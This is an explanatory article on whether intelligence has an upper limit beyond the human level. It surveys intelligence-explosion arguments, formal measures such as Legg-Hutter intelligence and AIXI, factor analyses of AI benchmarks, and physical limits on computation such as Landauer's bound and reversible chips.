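# Upper Limits on Intelligence Beyond the Human Level

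## What a ceiling on intelligence would be

An upper limit on intelligence is a level of cognitive capability that no thinking system could pass, whatever it was made of. Nobody has shown that the human level is such a limit, and machines have been better than any person at arithmetic for many decades and at chess since around the turn of the century. How far that lead can grow, and over how many tasks, is an open question. Possible limits include the laws of physics, the mathematical difficulty of some problems, a shortage of data, and the unpredictability of weather and of people.

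A ceiling is a level of performance that a system cannot exceed on a given task with given resources. A plateau is a region where further gains become very small or require very large resources, whether or not a ceiling lies above it. Few interesting tasks have a ceiling as clear as that of tic-tac-toe, where no one can do better than perfect play and most adults can play perfectly after a little practice.

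### From Good to Bostrom

The modern discussion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His definition sets a minimum level of intelligence, and his argument gives a reason to expect improvement beyond it, but neither identifies an upper limit.

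That gap is plain in a 1985 toy model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose research doubles computing speed every two years, and machines take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed both arguments in *The Singularity* (2010). He pointed out that finite energy alone rules out the infinite version, so the arguments can support at most a push towards the physical limits, whatever those are. He thought human processing was unlikely to be anywhere near them.

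Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then defined superintelligence without reference to an intelligence explosion, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*). Chalmers instead requires a system at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), requires one that is more capable than large organisations of people. A machine could comfortably meet Bostrom's definition and still fall well short of Chalmers's, so a claim that superintelligence is impossible means little until somebody says which definition it uses.

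Bostrom also divided superintelligence into three forms. One is speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does, only much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it about ten times sooner, while ten people searching at the same time would find it only slightly sooner than one person.

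A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Companies and academic fields are familiar but much weaker forms of collective intelligence. They do well on work that splits into parallel parts, but their members must spend time communicating, so a large company often reacts more slowly than any one of its employees.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better. Bostrom compares the gap to the one between people and animals that cannot acquire human cognitive skills even under intensive training by human instructors. More time or more animals would not help, and a quality superintelligence would surpass people in roughly the same way. This form is the hardest to reason about because nobody can describe from experience a skill that no human has. Bostrom held that any of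 the three forms could eventually build the other two, so all three have the same "indirect reach", even though each is better suited to different tasks at the outset. If he is right, a limit on one form need not be final. A collective that had stopped gaining from extra members could still have its members work on designing a better mind.

### Six places where progress could stop

Most talk of limits treats "the" ceiling as a single thing. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, separates several. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists six levels at which the capability of a self-improving AI might saturate, meaning that it flattens out as it nears a line it cannot cross:

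- Intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might face prediction problems that are intractable because the system is chaotic or because other agents are involved.
- Intelligence per unit of resource. With the best possible hardware and algorithms, a system is still confined to the matter and energy it can get. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it is slow.
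- The hardware paradigm. The best silicon chip that anyone could make may fall far below what physics allows for the same resources.
- The algorithmic paradigm. The best neural network may likewise fall far below the best use of the same computation.
- Training data. The available data leave out a good deal about many fields, especially knowledge that people cannot easily put into words and knowledge that depends on context. A very intelligent system could lack particular skills for want of anything to learn them from.
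- Earlier stalls. The ascent may give out before any of these levels because of some limitation in the AI that started it.

Ord does not say how high these levels are or claim to know which one a real system would meet first. An intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence. Ord points out that writers often assume, without defending it, that an explosion would reach those limits, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. If progress stops earlier, forecasts based on perfect rationality describe a machine that will not exist, and two explosions with different starting points could end at different heights.

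He names two ways a system could stop improving. It may run out of room as it approaches some kind of perfection, or it may strain under its own growing size and complexity. That strain can halt improvement while the system is still far from optimal in any sense.

The levels also differ in how firmly they limit a system. A chip paradigm or a family of algorithms limits a system only for as long as the system uses it. A machine that had exhausted silicon would have good reason to look for a replacement, though it might not find one. A system that had reached the limits of intelligence itself could not get past them by switching to something else.

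Past growth gives little warning of a ceiling. The textbook model of growth that levels off is the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where A is the level reached so far, k the initial growth rate and K the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, growth runs at 99% of the exponential rate, a difference too small for noisy measurements of AI capability to detect. The slowdown becomes obvious only around the halfway mark, where growth has dropped to half the exponential rate. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) uses world population as a cautionary example. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model extrapolated the acceleration to an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Neither steep growth nor the certainty that it will eventually slow shows how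 far off the ceiling is.

### Existence, distance and relevance

The most common mistake in arguments about limits is to confuse three claims: that a limit exists, that it is close to the human level, and that it restricts performance on tasks that matter.

The least contested claim is that a ceiling exists. Ord reports that self-improving AI is generally expected to level off at some point. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the idea that AI progress may keep accelerating, but they still hold that continued progress far beyond the human level would not make a system omnipotent.

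It is harder to tell how far people are from a ceiling. Sotala describes an argument, which he finds in Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016), that extra intelligence brings little benefit beyond a certain point. The argument is that the world is so unpredictable that a reasoner has to spend exponentially more resources to weigh the growing number of possible futures. Sotala accepts that the limits to prediction are real, but replies that this doesn't mean people are close to them. That is correct, but it leaves open how far away they are, which someone has to measure for each task.

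Chalmers considers a subtler way the human level might be special. Humans might be at a local maximum, a point from which no easy path leads to greater intelligence even though far more intelligent minds are possible. He sees little reason to expect this in advance, but the possibility shows that how high the ceiling is and whether anyone can reach it from the human level are separate questions. Thorstad's objections mostly concern the second. He disputes the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate over many orders of magnitude, but he says his reasons for doubt do not make such growth physically impossible, so someone could accept all of them and still believe that the ceiling is enormously high.

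Ceilings also differ in relevance, and some, like the one on tic-tac-toe, don't limit anything people care about. Chalmers observes that people care about an intelligence explosion because of particular capacities, such as doing science, building weapons or bringing about peace. Whether each of these would rise along with the abilities that machines can improve in themselves is, he notes, a substantive question. A low ceiling on one capacity is therefore little evidence of a low ceiling on another. A machine that could never forecast the weather a year ahead might still write better software than any human team.

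### Flattening curves and bottlenecks

The distances at issue are so large that writers count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million. They most often count effective compute this way, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly rates. Each year, better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. Ten such years would bring a factor of 10 billion. They stress that all three rates are uncertain and that the errors compound.

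Effective compute is an input, and multiplying it by 10 billion may increase capability a great deal or rather little. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would let current designs excel in every field, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and many fields have no such check.

Diminishing returns, where each further unit of input adds less than the one before, are different from a ceiling, though the two are easily confused. The curve 1 − 1/x has a ceiling at 1. It climbs to 0.9 when x is 10 and to 0.99 when x is 100, but never reaches 1 however large x becomes. The base-ten logarithm of x rises by one each time x grows tenfold, so it reaches 1 at ten, 2 at a hundred and 6 at a million. On an ordinary graph it soon looks almost flat, but it eventually passes any given height.

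The same split appears when a system improves itself in rounds with diminishing returns. Suppose the first round adds 1 to its capability, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. As Ord notes, the total grows without bound even though the gains shrink towards zero. The growth is slow, and the total passes 5 after 83 rounds and 10 after more than 12,000. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% improvement leads to one of 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, halving each time. These gains shrink fast enough to create a ceiling about 21% above where the system began, even if they compound for ever.

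Evidence that progress is getting harder does not by itself show that it must stop. Economists' models cannot settle the question either. Ord points out that the standard models describe diminishing returns with a power law, which slows progress but can never stop it, and he calls this a by-product of the simple formula. Slightly more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling.

A change of scale can also make growth appear to flatten or stop flattening, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Whether growth has an upper bound depends less on the choice of scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. But for some pairs of measures, one is bounded and the other is not. In Ord's example of reliability, the average time a machine runs between mistakes can rise to infinity while its share of correct answers rises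 only to 100%.

With finite resources, diminishing returns also impose a ceiling in practice. If capability grows with the logarithm of computation, it has no upper limit in principle. But if the computation within reach is at most a trillion times today's, capability can rise by only twelve steps, one for each tenfold increase in computation.

The last tool is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, which says how much a whole job gains when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction p of the original time can be sped up by a factor s, the job as a whole speeds up by

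1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a research project takes 90 hours of thinking and 10 hours of waiting for an experiment that can't be sped up, making the thinking ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 19, a speed-up of a little over five times. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts it to 10.09 hours, and instantaneous thinking cuts it to 10, so faster thinking can speed up the project at most tenfold. Thorstad uses the same figures, nine-tenths and a factor of ten, in an argument he credits to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. He concludes that even one bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion.

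The arithmetic supports only the weaker conclusion that a fixed remainder limits how fast work gets done, not the level it finally reaches. Ord's version of a bottleneck is a minimum time for each round of self-improvement, since some steps, such as replacing today's chip-making technology, take decades. If every round takes at least a fixed time and raises capability by a fixed percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential, with no ceiling unless some other limit imposes one. A bounded speed-up can still be large. Ord reckons that research running at ten times its human pace would deliver a decade of progress every year.

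## Whether intelligence is one quantity and has a maximum

Intelligence can have a maximum only if it is a quantity, or at least a way to rank minds from lower to higher. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define such a quantity in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They compared psychologists' definitions and found a common core, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula that has a provable maximum.

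### The Legg-Hutter score

The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent π is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ, such as a chess game, a maze or a job, returns an observation and a reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

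The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, and each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on it too. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the definition.

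Agents score higher if they do well in many environments. Legg and Hutter think Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would beat it, since it would gain a little in almost every environment.

No score can exceed 1, because no agent can expect a total reward of more than 1 from any environment and the weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by its simplicity, works out the expected reward of every possible plan, and takes the first action of the best one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that some environments give no reward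 whatever the agent does, so even AIXI scores below 1.

This is a theorem, but it reveals little about how powerful a mind could be, just as an exam's top mark doesn't show how much there is to know. The bound comes from how Legg and Hutter define rewards. They needed the sum of an endless series of rewards to be finite, and the simplest way to ensure that was to allow only environments whose total reward is capped.

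The theorem also does not place people on the scale. Legg and Hutter expect a human to do well in very simple environments, but they note that much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether a person would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. Nobody can settle this by calculation, because the score is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build.

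AIXI is also uncomputable, so no machine can run it, but Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to its score. Their version of the score discounts later rewards, so an agent only needs to copy AIXI's choices for the first k steps from a stored table. But if an environment can respond in ten ways at each step, a table for twenty steps needs about 10^20 entries, and someone would have to know AIXI's choices to fill it in.

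AIXI's record is also an average, and Genewein and colleagues stress that it does not earn the highest reward in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, because AIXI starts with no knowledge of Earth, while an ordinary car system starts with a great deal. Genewein and colleagues reply in effect that AIXI is a learning procedure, and that a fair test would first give it the same training data as the ordinary system.

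### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or formally on the reference machine. This hardly matters for Kolmogorov complexity itself. Any universal computer can run programs written for another once it has a translator, so changing the machine adds at most the translator's length. A 100-bit translator makes a trivial difference to an object whose complexity is a billion bits. In the Legg-Hutter score, however, complexity appears in an exponent, so 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

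Leike and Hutter showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. Their example is an environment in which the first action AIXI takes, when defined with one reference machine, leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. A different reference machine can give this environment nearly all the weight, so that the same AIXI agent scores close to 0 and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. They also proved that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score very close to the maximum. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

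Experience corrects a bad starting point in pure prediction, but it may not do so for an agent that chooses its own actions. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a change of machine alters a predictor's total number of errors only by a constant. A predictor sees the right answer every time, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter construct an AIXI that begins almost certain that any departure from a fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields tolerable reward, this AIXI never departs from it and so never learns that its belief is wrong.

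Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, so the result does not show that every sensible choice gives a wild ranking. But nobody has defined "sensible", and they describe a failed attempt by Markus Müller in 2010 to find a natural machine. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine still leaves the choice of standard open. A highest score exists whichever machine one picks, but the choice affects which agents come near it. That is a serious weakness in a measure meant to compare the intelligence of two minds.

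### Scales that bend the same progress

Even a ranking that everyone accepted would leave open how far apart the minds on it are. Ord illustrates the problem with Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength in chess and Go. An Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual chess scale, a lead of d points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. Leaving draws aside, that gives:

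| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

If a chess program's rating rises by 100 points every year, the rating grows linearly, but the program's odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78% a year, and its chance of winning levels off just below 100%. Ord notes that papers often describe progress in computer chess as merely linear when they could just as fairly call it exponential.

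Reliability has the same ambiguity. A system that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point but fails a tenth as often. Which scale matters depends on the use. The improvement is barely noticeable on a single task, but it raises the chance of finishing a 100-step job, where every step must succeed, from 37% to 90%.

These examples show why Ord distinguishes between a measure going to infinity and a capability going to infinity. He borrows the distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. No change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre. The infinite time between mistakes in Ord's reliability example is like the infinity at the event horizon, because it disappears when reliability is measured as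 a percentage.

Ord applies this to the evaluation organisation METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in METR's test, but it might still learn poorly from experience or lack creativity. Another system might solve far harder problems with less computation.

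Rescaling can also remove a maximum. If the best possible Legg-Hutter score is M, one can replace each agent's score Υ by 1/(M − Υ). This preserves the ranking but makes AIXI's score infinite, so the scale has no finite maximum. Whether intelligence has a largest value is therefore partly a matter of convention. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether some system exists that no other system can beat, because that depends only on the ranking.

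### One factor or several

The formal definition assumes that performance in different environments should be combined into a single number. Psychologists have tested a related assumption on people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. Psychologists usually measure the strength of g by the largest share of the variation between people that a single weighted sum of their test scores can capture. This sum, called the first principal component, would capture about 10% of the variation with ten unrelated tests and 100% with ten perfectly correlated ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the typical figure for humans as 40–60%.

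That figure does not prove that one ability underlies all the tests. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical g, which is well established, from a causal g, which psychologists still dispute. If each test draws on a different but overlapping set of small processes, the scores will correlate even without a general ability. Many psychologists now prefer a hierarchy, with g at the top and more specialised abilities below it.

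For AI models the first factor is usually larger:

- In a study of 591 language models on 12 tests by Ilić and Gignac, a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor with 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.
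- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a first component with 79.4% across 12 benchmarks, using 96 model configurations that had scores on all of them.
- Krakauer obtained 90%, from 19 models and five benchmarks.

These percentages overstate the case for one general ability. In a group of children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size would be strongly correlated, because all three increase with age. AI models resemble that group because, as Krakauer notes, early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Models also train on overlapping data, and developers tune them to known benchmarks. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to about 60%. The adjustment also removes some real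 progress, so the true strength of the factor probably lies between the two figures.

Researchers disagree about what other factors, if any, explain models' scores beyond the first. Burnell and colleagues had earlier studied 29 models and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Zhu tried to predict each model's score on an economic benchmark, such as a test of paid professional work, from its scores on the other eleven benchmarks. Three factors predicted modestly better than one with linear methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The data seem to contain more than one factor, but the additional ones are weak.

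A single factor may explain less of the variation in AI models' scores than it used to. On a battery of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, when models specialised for reasoning arrived. The drop is suggestive at most, because the later group contains only four models, and so few would produce a large first component by chance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common.

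The Capabilities Index of the research group Epoch AI cannot show whether intelligence is one quantity, because it is built on the assumption of a single dimension. It is based on a method by Ho and colleagues (2025), who, as Zhu describes, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale for 179 models. Such an index is useful for following overall progress, but it could give the same score to two models with quite different strengths.

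All of these factors describe how members of a population differ from one another. An ability that every member has to the same degree contributes nothing to them, however important it is. A strong g among humans is therefore weak evidence about the abilities of a mind outside the human range. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) makes a similar point about method, calling the analogy between language models and human test-takers mathematical rather than cognitive. Genewein and colleagues expect actual AI systems to have jagged capabilities, far above people on some tasks and below them on others. A model can have such a profile even when benchmark scores rise and fall together across models, because the correlations don't depend on how difficult each benchmark is for a human.

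### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by adding up skills. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a high score shows skill rather than intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data. The paper defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Ord summarises this as capability per unit of input, where the inputs may include data, built-in knowledge and computation.

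Suppose two programs reach the same strength at a new game, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10 million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet would rate the first as much more intelligent. The difference matters for current models. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac saw their general factor as closer to crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and ability) than to fluid intelligence (the capacity to deal with new problems).

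Efficiency also has a theoretical limit. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI's method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments, so by that standard no learner could get more out of the same data. This limit doesn't cap skill, because an inefficient learner with vast amounts of data and computation could still outperform an efficient one at every task. Its intelligence would be low by Chollet's definition, but that would be little reassurance. The definition matters most when data are scarce or the situation is new, because a system then can't make up for inefficiency with more data and computation.

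### Kelly's argument from many dimensions

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly draws a stronger conclusion from the variety of mental abilities. He claims that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. In his view, minds differ in kind and cannot be ranked on a single scale.

The premise may well be true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Having several dimensions means that some pairs cannot be ranked, as when one suitcase is taller and the other wider. But one member of a pair can still be ahead on every dimension, as when one suitcase is taller, wider and deeper than the other.

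To rule that out, Kelly argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind cannot beat specialists at their own work. Trade-offs do constrain designs that share the same limits. A car designer has to give up some speed for fuel economy, yet a modern car can beat one from the 1920s on both. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on the energy from a few meals a day, but a data centre does not. A system also doesn't need one program to do everything. It can pass each task to the best of its many specialist programs and match all of them, apart from the overhead of choosing the right one.

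Leike and Hutter provide the best support for Kelly's conclusion, though their paper is not about him. They proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For example, even an agent that does nothing does better than AIXI in some environment. To prove the result, they take any two agents that behave differently and find a moment when the two choose different actions. They then construct an environment that leads up to that moment, and afterwards rewards one agent's choice forever and punishes the other's.

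If the range of tasks includes every computable environment, no system could outperform humans on every task, because some of those environments exist only to punish one particular choice. By the same reasoning, humans don't outperform mice on every task, and a chess grandmaster doesn't outperform someone who moves pieces at random. The argument is therefore no special reason to doubt that machines could be superhuman. On a list of tasks that people care about, one system may well outperform another on every task, and whether it does is an empirical question.

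The number of dimensions does affect how likely this is. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of beating the best humans in each of 50 domains, and that success in one domain has no bearing on the others. Its chance of winning in all 50 is then only about 0.5%. If success in one domain guaranteed success in the rest, the chance would be 90%. Correlations between benchmarks are therefore relevant to Kelly's claim, because the more closely abilities move together, the less a large number of dimensions reduces the machine's chance of winning in all of them. The chance also depends on the standard used. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in "virtually all" domains, and if that allows up to three exceptions out of 50, the chance in the independent case rises to about 25%.

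## Physical limits on computation: energy, speed and memory

A thinking machine is a physical object, so physics limits its energy efficiency, speed and memory. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, a given amount of energy allows a maximum number of operations per second, and a region of a given size and energy can store a maximum number of bits. Today's computers are many orders of magnitude away from all three limits, and current chip designs will probably run into engineering limits long before they reach these physical ones.

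### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One joule, about the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, is enough for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures at this minimum.

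The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains why erasing a bit can release heat. The microscopic laws of physics are one-to-one, so two different states of an isolated system never turn into the same state. A bit erased to 0 may have been 0 or 1 before, and the bit itself no longer shows which. That information must remain elsewhere in the system. If it ends up in the random motion of molecules, their entropy rises by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

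The limit applies only to erasing information. In the 1950s John von Neumann wrongly speculated that every logical operation had to dissipate this minimum energy. The operation NOT swaps 0 and 1, so anyone can recover the input from the output, and in principle it need not dissipate any energy. The operation AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The other three pairs of inputs all give 0, so a circuit that keeps only the output loses information and must dissipate energy.

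Cooling the computer lowers the minimum energy it needs but does not reduce total energy use on Earth. The heat has to be pumped from the cold chip into warmer surroundings, and even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the cooling saves.

### How much conventional chips can still improve

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, uses 700 watts to perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 1.4 × 10^12 per joule. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The energy the H100 uses for one FLOP could erase about 250 million bits at Landauer's limit.

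Conventional designs can close only part of that gap. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much by adding up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. (CMOS is the standard technology for making chips.) A transistor can't switch at Landauer's minimum, because stray heat would then flip bits at random, and reliability probably takes ten to a hundred times more energy. They assumed a range of 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules per switch, and 30 to 3,000 switches for an operation on 4-bit numbers. The figure of 30 comes from a bare multiplying circuit of 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The figure of 3,000 allows for control circuitry.

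The wires are at least as important as the transistors. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with its length and with the square of the voltage, and shrinking the transistors does little to reduce the energy per unit of length. Ho and colleagues sampled all these quantities at random from plausible ranges, and their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency.

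The uncertainty is large, with one standard deviation either way spanning gains of about 40 to 1,000 times. The efficiency of graphics chips had been doubling roughly every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years from 2023. Newer chips have already achieved some of that gain.

In Ord's terms, this is a ceiling on a hardware paradigm. The estimate leaves out optical wiring, carbon nanotubes, designs that merge memory with logic, and any circuit that avoids losing the energy stored in its transistors. It also covers only energy, which is not yet the main expense. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000.

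### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit does not apply to a computer that never erases anything, but ordinary programs erase information constantly. When a machine adds 3 and 5, it typically keeps the 8 and discards the 3 and the 5. They cannot be recovered from the 8 alone, since 1 and 7 also add up to 8. A reversible adder would output 3 and 8, so the 5 could be recovered by subtraction.

Any logical function can be computed this way. The standard building block is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores all three bits, so the gate loses no information.

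A long reversible computation produces intermediate results that eventually fill the memory, and erasing them would use the energy that reversibility had saved. Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973. As Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* describes it, the machine runs forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the whole process backwards to its starting state. Running backwards undoes the intermediate results, so nothing has to be erased. The method takes roughly twice as many steps and needs enough memory to hold the intermediate results until they are undone.

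Every physical machine makes mistakes, and correcting them still produces some heat, because the machine has to get rid of the information about what went wrong. Lloyd gives this heat as kT ln 2 for each faulty bit, where T is now the temperature of the surroundings. A machine that makes one error in a billion operations would therefore dissipate at least a billionth of Landauer's minimum per operation.

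A reversible chip uses more energy per operation the faster it runs. A conventional chip changes its voltages abruptly and loses the stored energy as heat, whereas a reversible chip must change them gradually so that most of the energy flows back to the power supply. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London start-up Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts the energy use to a quarter. Two chips running at half speed would therefore match the original speed on half the power. Cutting the energy per operation a hundredfold would take a hundred times as many chips, each running at a hundredth of the speed.

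At 2023 prices, if a reversible chip cost as much as an H100 and drew as much power at full speed, replacing one chip with two would cost an extra $30,000 and save only about $1,500 of electricity over five years. Reversible computing becomes attractive when chips are cheap compared with energy, or when a data centre can't get more power.

Reversible computing hardware is at an early stage. In August 2025 Vaire tested a chip called Ice River, which used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. In May the company had spoken of 50%, as Kahn (2025) reported in *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI*. The two figures may differ partly because they refer to different circuits. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery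 factor of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. If the factor is the ratio of energy used without recovery to energy used with it, the savings are 44% and 29%.

Either would be a small step towards the gains that theory allows, since a 30% saving is less than a fifth of an order of magnitude. Earley told eeNews Europe that the chip's logic was deliberately simple and that the next chip would aim for competitive performance (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*). Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept in April 2026. Vaire says it believes that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Outside engineers interviewed by Science News were impressed but expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

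### Limits on speed and memory

Landauer's limit concerns energy that a computer turns into heat. A different limit involves the energy it contains, whether or not it uses any up. To perform an operation, a physical system has to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least πħ/2E seconds to do so, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most

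2E / πħ

operations per second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule it contains.

Dividing the work among many processors suits some problems better, but it does not raise the limit that energy sets on total speed. If a thousand logic gates share the energy that one gate had, each runs at a thousandth of the speed.

Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar bound, usually stated as mc²/h, where m is the computer's mass, c the speed of light and h Planck's constant, equal to 2πħ. For one kilogram, the bound is 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the energy-time uncertainty relation. The Margolus-Levitin theorem gives the idea a firmer basis and, for the same mass, yields a figure four times higher.

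For memory, the most general limit is the Bekenstein bound, after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A sphere of radius R that contains total energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, that is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Only a black hole actually reaches the bound, and a black hole of one kilogram is so small, with a radius of 1.5 × 10^−27 metres, that it could hold only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, about five million gigabytes. Squeezing a computer makes it quicker to send signals across, but it leaves less room for memory.

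### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied these limits to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. A kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc², and the Margolus-Levitin formula gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second for that energy. An H100 is more than 30 orders of magnitude slower.

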